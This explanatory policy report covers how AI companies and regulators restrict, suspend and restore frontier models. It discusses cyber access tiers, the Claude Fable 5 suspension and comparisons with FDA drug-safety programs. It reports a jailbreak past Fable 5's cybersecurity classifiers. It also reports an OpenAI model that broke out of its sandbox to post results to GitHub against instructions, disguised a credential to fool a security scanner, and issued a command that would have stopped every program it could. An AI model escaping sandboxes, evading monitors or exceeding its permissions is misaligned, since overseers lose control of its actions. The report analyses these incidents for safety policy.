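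Access to the strongest model may not have been the main obstacle to repairs. Anthropic also reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These customers were fixing their own code with paid staff and did not need to coordinate with volunteers. The report's figures are not directly comparable, because they may cover flaws of different severity, but they suggest that funding maintainers could do as much good as admitting another participant to a restricted tier.

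All these figures come from the provider, and they measure the benefit of giving defenders access. They don't include an estimate of how many attacks the restriction prevented.

Evidence on false positives is mostly anecdotal. Vaughan lists complaints from developers whose work was unrelated to attacks, including one who was tidying a user interface. Both companies admit that approved users are still wrongly blocked and accept reports of these errors, but neither publishes how often they happen.

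The identity checks also produce errors. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the ID check and still being rejected. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly, and a teammate got into OpenAI's program after trying several devices. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not explain the result and that the program allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now sometimes offers another attempt, but its support staff still cannot overturn a decision.

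In another case, OpenAI itself was at fault. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It has not said how many accounts were affected or whether the problem had let in people OpenAI should have rejected.

The documents describing these programs include no figures from either company on misuse by approved users. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the case for tiers depends on verified users being safer than other users. Both companies keep the records they would need to count any approved accounts they have closed for abuse.

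### What an identity check cannot establish

A criminal or a disgruntled employee with a valid passport can pass an identity check. The providers' best reply is that people who have given their real names are easier to investigate afterwards, which should discourage some abuse. This deterrent is weaker for people who live where the relevant police can't reach them, or who act for a government.

The higher tiers ask about an applicant's employer, past work and purpose as well as identity. But a provider would also need to know whether the user has permission to attack a particular system. This is hard to judge from a conversation, because a professional could make similar requests when testing a client's network and when attacking a stranger's. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorized. For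 now, both companies depend heavily on users' promises.

Members can also lend their accounts or have them stolen. The hardware key makes it much harder to steal an account by tricking its owner, but it doesn't protect the account if the owner hands over the key or an intruder already controls the owner's computer. Companies can also have their API keys stolen, which are the passwords that programs use to reach a model. In Defense Access, these keys currently expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them from December 15, 2026. In the case Anthropic described, an attacker used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. With the seven-day limit, the attacker would have needed another key after a week at most.

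Limiting the number of users reduces how many people could betray an organization's trust. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic counts every administrator as a user, and an organization that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. These measures make lending and theft of access less likely and easier to notice. They can't rule out a willing insider, so monitoring has to continue after approval.

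### Who is left out

The strictest requirements suit large organizations. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or similar proof. Independent researchers cannot apply, however skilled they are. Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two weeks but says demand is causing delays, which is a long time for a firm to wait when its client has just been hacked.

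Access can also depend on where an organization operates and whom it serves. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the legal environment in which an organization operates, and the risk that someone could divert the organization's access or force the organization to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI names defense and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users.

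There are sensible reasons for such caution, but it is unfair to individuals. A hospital security officer in an excluded country faces the same criminals as one in Ohio and may have fewer colleagues to help. The officer can still use both companies' default models to review code and patch known flaws.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a program that helps small organizations by letting larger, approved security companies use the restricted models on behalf of their customers. Only the security companies have access, so OpenAI can vet dozens of partners instead of many thousands of customers. Anthropic permits a similar arrangement, in which the customer receives a finished report or repaired code but never prompts the model. In September OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidized access for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities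 and community banks, starting in the United States.

This arrangement suits a water utility that would have hired a consultant anyway, but it is less useful to the volunteers and independent researchers who find many flaws in open-source software, because they have no client to pay a partner's fees.

### How long the head start lasts

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls "fall apart" once capable models are widely available. One of their reasons is that an attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no cost makes a profit even if most attempts fail, so a model somewhat worse than the best one may be good enough.

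The providers largely accept the premise. OpenAI predicted in February that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be available, and Anthropic predicted the same in May. They justify tiers as a way to give defenders a head start, but its value depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Anthropic normally publishes a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it so that maintainers have time to fix it, and Epoch AI estimates that open models are about three months behind on average. On those figures, the head start covers roughly one round of finding and fixing vulnerabilities if maintainers can keep up, and the results from May suggest that many could not.

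Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that are good at attacking, so that they can predict how criminals will use such agents. But they would confine these agents to audited test environments and give the public only defensive versions trained on the findings. Their alternative therefore also needs access controls, which weakens their case against such controls. Their argument is stronger as a warning that defenders waste a head start unless they use it to practice against realistic attacks.

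### Who should set the tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own admission rules, judge the applications and publish whatever results they choose. They also compete for the same customers, who may prefer the company with the easier check. The forum user whom OpenAI rejected had planned to buy a more expensive subscription if it approved the application.

Toh and Jain want regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide instead. They propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use the first, AI for Learning, even anonymously. The second, AI for Exploration, would be for researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as models become more capable. The third, Full-Scale Frontier AI, would be open only to vetted organizations with a recognized purpose, and the provider would log their use.

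A regulator would assign each system a tier on four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest result would decide:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequence, use and safety)

This rule prevents a company from labeling a powerful model as educational to avoid controls, but it could also be very restrictive. On their autonomy scale of 0 to 4, Toh and Jain would push a system toward the top tier at level 3, when it works for long periods with authority to take outside actions. Coding agents already do this for many ordinary programmers. Taken literally, the rule could limit such agents to vetted organizations even when their other abilities are modest. Toh and Jain report no trial of the proposal and do not estimate how many users each tier would exclude.

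The European Union leaves more of the choice to companies. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the Code requires a provider that finds a severe risk unacceptable to restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. The safeguards it suggests include controlling access to the model and filtering training data. A company can therefore stage its release, starting with vetted users and admitting more as monitoring shows how they use the model. It may instead rely on other safeguards if it can show that they are sufficient.

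The U.S. government already has some influence over access for the most sensitive uses, because it takes part in reviewing applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access. This gives applicants a check on Anthropic's judgment, but it may not reassure a foreign electric utility that would have to describe its weaknesses to gain access.

### Anthropic's hold on general release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to set out the company's approach to slowing down when safety measures fall behind. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which tests had found "not yet at the standard" that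 more capable models require. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reports the pause.

The decision follows from the weakness in all access tiers. Most people use the default version without applying for special permission, and its classifiers have to stop any attackers among them. If those classifiers are too weak, checking the identity of penetration testers does not help. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in May, when it kept Mythos-class models from the public because no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards.

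The hold delays access for everyone waiting for a new model, including the large majority with no interest in hacking. Unlike the suspension of Fable 5 in June, it doesn't take a model away from people who already use it. Anthropic accepted a similar delay internally when it limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

In the statement Johnson quotes, Amodei does not specify the standard or how far the classifiers fell short of it, so outsiders cannot judge when the hold should end. Competition may also affect the timing. Customers who want a stronger model can buy one from another company during the hold, and Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it.

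## Withdrawing a system or feature and restoring it under new conditions

Withdrawing a model interrupts the work of customers who depend on it, whereas delaying a new one lets them carry on with what they have. A company that may have to withdraw a model at short notice needs to decide in advance what would justify it, who would keep access and what everyone else would use in the meantime.

### Planning for an urgent restriction

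O'Brien and colleagues propose a procedure with four stages, which they adapted from the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents.

To prepare, a company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and chooses triggers, the observations that would start a response. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or to design a harmless organism by the same methods. The company calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to a list of customers whose work is safety-critical. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of the model until the company fixes the problem.

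The older model in that example is a fallback system. Ordinary software or a human operator can also serve as one. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to state in their contracts that they may suddenly restrict a model, and to require customers in critical fields to keep a backup ready. Contracts that promise a minimum level of service should make an exception for emergencies. Otherwise the company may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model too soon.

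Somebody also needs the authority to act. Toyota lets any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain computing power. When customers mark more than 3% of its replies as unsatisfactory, software automatically suspends the service for all but essential customers. At about five in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down without asking anyone.

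In the monitoring stage, the company keeps testing the released model, checks requests and replies for dangerous material, and collects reports from users, journalists and outside researchers. Staff must separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless events such as authorized tests. If the triggers are too sensitive, staff learn to ignore alarms, or the company withdraws a model unnecessarily. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for a shutdown.

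Execution starts once staff confirm an incident. The company alerts the government, judges how serious the problem is, contains it and moves critical customers to their fallback systems. During recovery, the company repairs the model, ideally has outsiders test the repair, and investigates why earlier checks missed the problem. The paper calls for an "extremely high bar" before a company restores a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, but it lists the requirements for restoring a model among its unanswered questions. Anthropic and the US government had to settle those requirements during a dispute in June 2026.

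### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that sent risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

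According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and intervened on June 12, three days after the release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter. He barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license, wherever they were, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

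Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone the same day. A rushed identity check might not have helped either, since foreign residents can hold American driver's licenses. Anthropic's other models remained available.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for approved organizations using Mythos 5 and for their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, nearly three weeks after the public lost access to it following three days of use.

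### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain the danger. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from officials speaking to reporters, and the officials' explanations differ.

One official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Semafor's *White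 House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives a third explanation, a fear that an organization in China had gained access to Mythos.

The two sides also disagree about how the order came about. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to the news site We Got This Covered, which summarizes Politico's reporting, the official also said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, but people close to Anthropic disputed his account and described a 90-minute deadline.

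Each explanation requires a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a classifier that Amazon had bypassed, but a better classifier on Fable 5 would do little about Chinese access to Mythos. The official who spoke to Axios gave another condition, largely outside Anthropic's control, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

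Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that no leading company could release a new model under the standard applied to Fable 5.

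The government can reasonably act quickly if officials believe a very capable hacking tool has lost its safeguards, because waiting for a full technical review could be reckless. O'Brien and colleagues also put containment before repair. But urgency doesn't justify failing to tell the company and its customers in writing what would end the restriction.

The legal basis was also new. A Harvard Law Review blog essay discusses whether an AI company "exports" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt and gets a reply. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent to Lutnick six days after the order, raised similar questions about what this use of export law would mean for other AI developers.

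### The new classifier

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones that could serve either attack or defense. They also block requests that are probably harmless but close to the boundary, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, accepting more false positives to miss fewer dangerous requests.

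The margin also affects how much harm a jailbreak can do. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor because it produced only routine defensive work that the classifiers had blocked out of caution.

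Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. At a block rate of exactly 99%, about one attempt in a hundred would get through, although Anthropic expects any resulting answer to be too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

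The classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that within days of the return, users complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. The biology complaints probably had another cause, because Anthropic had been blocking almost all biology requests since launch.

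Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's experts thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

### What other models could already do

Anthropic checked whether other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass.

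On this evidence, an attacker who wanted those results could have used another product. The suspension did not remove the ability from Anthropic's own service either, since Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. The new classifier has the same limitation, because it passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That model can find the same flaws, though it may refuse some of the requests under its own safeguards.

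Anthropic's test doesn't rule out that the technique unlocked something on Fable 5 that weaker models could not match. Those models can reproduce Amazon's examples, but the examples were only a sample of what the technique could extract. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Outside testers could have checked by using the technique on problems that the weaker models fail to solve and publishing how often it worked.

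If the technique had unlocked such abilities, withdrawing a single product would have made sense, because attackers would have had no equivalent to switch to. Restricting one product is most effective when it is well ahead of its competitors in the dangerous skill, but then users with a legitimate need for the skill have no substitute either. For two weeks, Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities. O'Brien and colleagues would have put some of these partners on the list of exempt customers from the start.

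Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to switch models or do without. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to look for tools that adopt the newest model automatically, and to check that a replacement met their promises to customers before sending work to it. Neither Anthropic's June 30 post nor the law firm's guide includes figures on how many customers left for competitors, the most direct measure of displacement.

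O'Brien and colleagues worried that a company that withdraws a model out of caution would lose customers to less careful competitors. A government order against one company can have the same effect, although competitors also faced government requirements soon after the Fable 5 order. OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models, so it accounts for substitutes. The others are how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

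An agreed scale could provide the threshold for withdrawal that was missing in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether the same report was an emergency. But the proposal Anthropic published on June 30 set no score at which a company should withdraw a model or a government should order the withdrawal.

### Loosening the filters

Anthropic has since relaxed several of the restrictions on the Fable models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), published on August 7, reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related redirections by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or study for a biology exam. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

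Anthropic changed its cybersecurity rules in the next version, Fable 5.1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, the main subject of Amazon's report. Anthropic still sent requests for penetration testing and attack code to Opus models. In its technical report, it acknowledged that Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

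Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives separate reductions of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If these reductions are comparable with the earlier ones, cybersecurity blocks fell to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of their level under the earlier Fable 5 safeguards, and biology blocks to 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of their level at launch. These are only rough estimates because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products.

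Much of the burden was therefore temporary. Anthropic argues that starting with a very broad biology classifier, rather than waiting for a precise one, let it release Fable 5 earlier by weeks or months. Most users benefited from this trade-off, but it was a bad one for biologists.

It is harder to tell whether the looser filters are equally safe. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but a count of blocked requests doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through. Within months, Anthropic was letting the public do something the government had treated as an emergency in June. The change fits Anthropic's view that looking for flaws is mostly defensive work, but a company under pressure from frustrated customers might have made the same choice.

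### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI also withdrew a model in 2026, but only its own staff were using it. The model could work on a problem for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes the incidents that led the company to pause internal access.

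In one evaluation, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. But the benchmark's public instructions asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted its work to GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it. Earlier models usually stopped at such barriers, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught the new behavior.

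OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later record-breaking entries credited it. The leak did no damage because it revealed only a better training method, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous result either.

During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole series of actions, because a series can be unacceptable even if each step looks fine. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. Leaving the decision to the user keeps false alarms from ruining days of work, but it relies on the judgment of someone who wants the task finished.

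OpenAI tested the repair by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It timed out before running, so it was partly luck that it did no damage.

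OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It gave no detection rates and did not describe any outside testing before the return, a step O'Brien and colleagues would want for a dangerous model. The withdrawal caused little disruption because only a limited group of employees lost access. The first version of the safeguards interrupted them more than necessary, and the company was still adjusting it.

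### Grok's image tools and Waymo's freeway rides

X and Waymo each removed part of a service and left the rest running. X responded to the flood of sexualized images in January 2026 by putting Grok's image creation behind a paywall and, about a week later, announcing measures against images that undress real people.

The paywall reduced the number of images on X, by Conger and colleagues' count, but free users could regain the function by subscribing. Payment is a poor condition for lifting a safety restriction, because it doesn't show that a customer is trustworthy or make the function safer. The second measure was better because it targeted the abuse and left subscribers free to make other pictures. X has no reason to restore the function it removed, since few people have a legitimate need to edit images of strangers to undress them.

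On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's self-driving taxis from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

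The restriction covers the type of road where the failures occurred, so most passengers keep the service. Its effect on safety also depends on what the remaining passengers use instead. Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, passengers who switch to human drivers may be at greater risk. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave around a closed lane or a police roadblock, the situations that worried California.

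Waymo needs California's permission to return to the state's freeways, but it can end its own pause elsewhere. The company had already paused and resumed freeway rides once in 2026 before this pause.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who restricted it | What users lost | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US government, then Anthropic | The whole model, for everyone | Government approval, given after Anthropic added a classifier |
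| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI | Internal access to the model | New safeguards and a replay test, then limited access |
| Grok on X | X | Image creation for free users, then undressing of real people for all | A subscription, for ordinary images only |
| Waymo | California, then Waymo | Driverless freeway rides | State permission in California, Waymo's own decision elsewhere |

Anthropic turned off Fable 5 within hours of the order. X started charging for the function eight days after the surge of images began, and took about another week to deal with the abuse itself. OpenAI has not published the dates of its incidents or its pause.

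The quickest response was also the least precise. The government was worried about foreign users interested in hacking, but Americans who used Fable 5 to write reports lost it too. A restriction by subject would have been much narrower. Anthropic had released the model with almost all biology requests blocked, and it could have prepared a similar switch that sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8. That would have frustrated programmers until the repair was finished but left most other users unaffected. Anthropic could no longer do this once the order arrived, because Lutnick had restricted access to the models for any purpose.

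Waymo's restriction was easier to target because a driverless car can detect whether it is on a freeway, while a language model often cannot determine whether a programmer owns the code she is testing. AI companies can still prepare controls that restrict particular subjects, functions or groups of customers, and test them before an emergency, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

The conditions for return were unclear in most of these cases. OpenAI gave the fullest account of what it had changed, but only after restoring access, and it alone decided whether the changes were enough. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and officials outside the Commerce Department mentioned conditions ranging from fixing the jailbreak to stronger government security. An order that specified which abilities the model must not reveal, and who would test for them, would have given Anthropic a reason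 to look for related weaknesses. Without such an order, its safest course was to block the technique the government had complained about, and the only block rate it published is for that technique.

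## How drug programs restrict use, and what they achieved

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, nobody had written down what would end the order. The United States has a more settled procedure for restricting risky medicines. Congress has defined when the FDA may attach conditions to a drug, what those conditions may be, how much they may hinder patients' access to it, and when the manufacturer must report on them. The FDA has had these powers since 2008, but for most of its programs nobody has published good evidence that they prevent harm.

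### What the FDA can require

A REMS manages one or more specific risks of a drug with measures beyond the printed label. The FDA decides what the program must contain, and the manufacturer writes, runs and pays for it.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013) describes how the FDA decides whether a drug needs a program. Before approving a drug, the agency considers how many people are likely to use it, how serious their disease is, how much benefit is expected, how long treatment lasts, how serious and common the side effects are, and whether the active ingredient is new to the US market. After approval, it can require a program if new safety information leads it to conclude that one is needed for the benefits to outweigh the risks. It required one for the antidepressant Wellbutrin after reports of suicide-related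 events in patients taking it to quit smoking.

The mildest programs only inform patients through a leaflet or doctors through letters. Elements to assure safe use (ETASU) are much stricter, and by law the FDA may impose them only on a drug it would otherwise refuse to approve or take off the market.

Congress listed six kinds of element, and one program can combine several. Two of the examples below come from FDA's *REMS Update* (2013), a set of slides for a stakeholder meeting.

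| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Training or certification for prescribers | Vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug that can cause fatal heart rhythms |
| Certification for pharmacies and clinics that dispense the drug | Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that can lead to a rare brain infection |
| Dispensing only in certain settings | Long-acting olanzapine injections, which can cause sudden deep sedation |
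| Evidence that the patient can use the drug safely | Isotretinoin, which requires a negative pregnancy test |
| Monitoring of each patient | Bosentan, which requires monthly liver tests |
| A registry of all patients | Fast-acting fentanyl, since the FDA tightened its program in 2020 |

Each element must address a specific serious risk named on the label. It must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", particularly for people with life-threatening diseases or trouble getting care. It should also fit the way pharmacies and hospitals already work, as far as practicable. A manufacturer that violates its program risks fines of up to $250,000 per violation, or up to $10 million if the violation continues, and may not ship the drug while out of compliance.

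Manufacturers must normally assess a program after 18 months, three years and seven years. The FDA can then tighten, loosen or end it, and manufacturers can propose changes. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, treats this flexibility as a great advantage, because the FDA no longer has to choose between leaving a drug on the market and banning it.

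The FDA restricted the use of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, because of a suspected risk of heart attacks, and later ended the program. Boudes (2017), in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMSs)*, says the FDA ended it because the data had not documented that risk. He examined 42 ETASU programs and counted three that the FDA had discontinued.

### One prescription under iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that resists other treatment, but it can cause miscarriages and serious birth defects. Since approving it in 1982, the FDA has overseen a series of programs to prevent pregnancies during treatment. Under SMART, the program before iPLEDGE, doctors put a sticker on the prescription to vouch for the pregnancy tests, and pharmacists had to trust it. More than a third of women under SMART did not get the tests they were supposed to have before starting the drug, according to *What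 Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*

iPLEDGE replaced the stickers with a central database in 2006. Suppose a 22-year-old woman with scarring acne wanted the drug in 2019, under the rules that *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* describes. Her doctor, her pharmacy and the drug's suppliers were already in the database, and she had to register as well. She had to choose two forms of contraception and begin using them at least a month before the first capsule. A declaration of complete abstinence could take their place, as *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* notes. She also needed two negative pregnancy tests before she could start.

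The second test opened a seven-day window. Within it, the doctor had to record the negative result and confirm that the patient had received counseling and was using both methods. The patient then had to log in, confirm the two methods and answer questions about the risks. Before handing over the capsules, the pharmacist had to request authorization from the system, which either approved a supply of at most 30 days or refused.

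She repeated the same steps every month and kept using both methods for a month after the last dose. She had to wait 19 days to try again if she missed the first window, and take another test if she missed a later one.

A course often lasts about five months. If a patient had an independent 5% chance of missing each month's window, for example because of a late appointment or an out-of-stock pharmacy, her chance of at least one interruption would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

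The central database was also a single point of failure. On December 13, 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new website, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. Callers waited on hold for hours while prescription windows expired. The outage also produced false positives by cutting off men, who were not at risk of the pregnancies the program exists to prevent.

The program for clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, had failed in a similar way a month earlier, when it too changed systems. The FDA had to decide how to respond after the breakdown, and it let pharmacists dispense without an authorization because patients who stop clozapine abruptly can relapse into psychosis. A provider or regulator can plan for such a failure by deciding beforehand whether a broken check should block everyone or let everyone through.

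In November 2023 the FDA told isotretinoin's manufacturers to end the 19-day lockout, let doctors accept home pregnancy tests during treatment, and stop requiring monthly counseling records for patients who cannot become pregnant.

### Pregnancies before and after iPLEDGE

The best comparison comes from Kaiser Permanente, a health system whose records cover both prescriptions and pregnancies. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) followed 8,344 patients in California who could become pregnant, over the last two years of SMART and the first two of iPLEDGE. The researchers checked medical charts to confirm each case.

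Fetal exposures fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that chance could easily explain. There were only 29 exposures in all, about 18 under SMART and 11 under iPLEDGE, judging from the published rates. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk under iPLEDGE with the risk under SMART, was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.61. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of almost two thirds to an increase of more than half.

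The 9,912 courses in this study were too few to tell whether iPLEDGE works, though the result is often summarized as evidence that it doesn't. The researchers would have needed about 15,000 courses in each period, roughly three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the rate. They also compared two restrictive programs, so the study cannot establish how many exposures would occur if doctors could prescribe isotretinoin like any other drug.

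Reporting data cover far more pregnancies but are harder to interpret. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme* puts the number of reported pregnancies among US patients at more than 4,600 between 2006 and 2017. The rate peaked at 0.65% in iPLEDGE's first year and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%. Better counting may partly explain the early peak, since more pregnancies are recorded when a new program asks about them every month. In an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Fetal exposure to isotretinoin still persists ‘at unacceptable levels’*, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler pointed out that the rate had stopped falling after 2011. The data do not show whether iPLEDGE caused the earlier fall.

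Canada has a much looser, voluntary program. It calls for written consent, two negative tests and two reliable forms of contraception, but no database stops pharmacies from dispensing the drug when these are missing. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarizes a cohort study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces, in which researchers found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on how they defined a pregnancy. The patients took 102,308 courses, so the rate was between 1.8 and 3.6 pregnancies per 1,000 courses. Kaiser's rate under iPLEDGE falls inside that range. If the American system's extra steps prevented most of the pregnancies that a voluntary program misses, one would expect a clearer gap, but this is weak evidence because the two countries differ in contraception, abortion access and record-keeping.

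There is also reason to doubt that more testing would help much, because a pregnancy test only finds a pregnancy that has already begun. *What Is the Best Approach* cites an estimate that under SMART only 13% of exposed pregnancies existed before treatment started. Even perfect testing before treatment would have missed the other 87%, which mostly followed failed attempts at abstinence, ineffective or irregular contraception, and unexpected sex.

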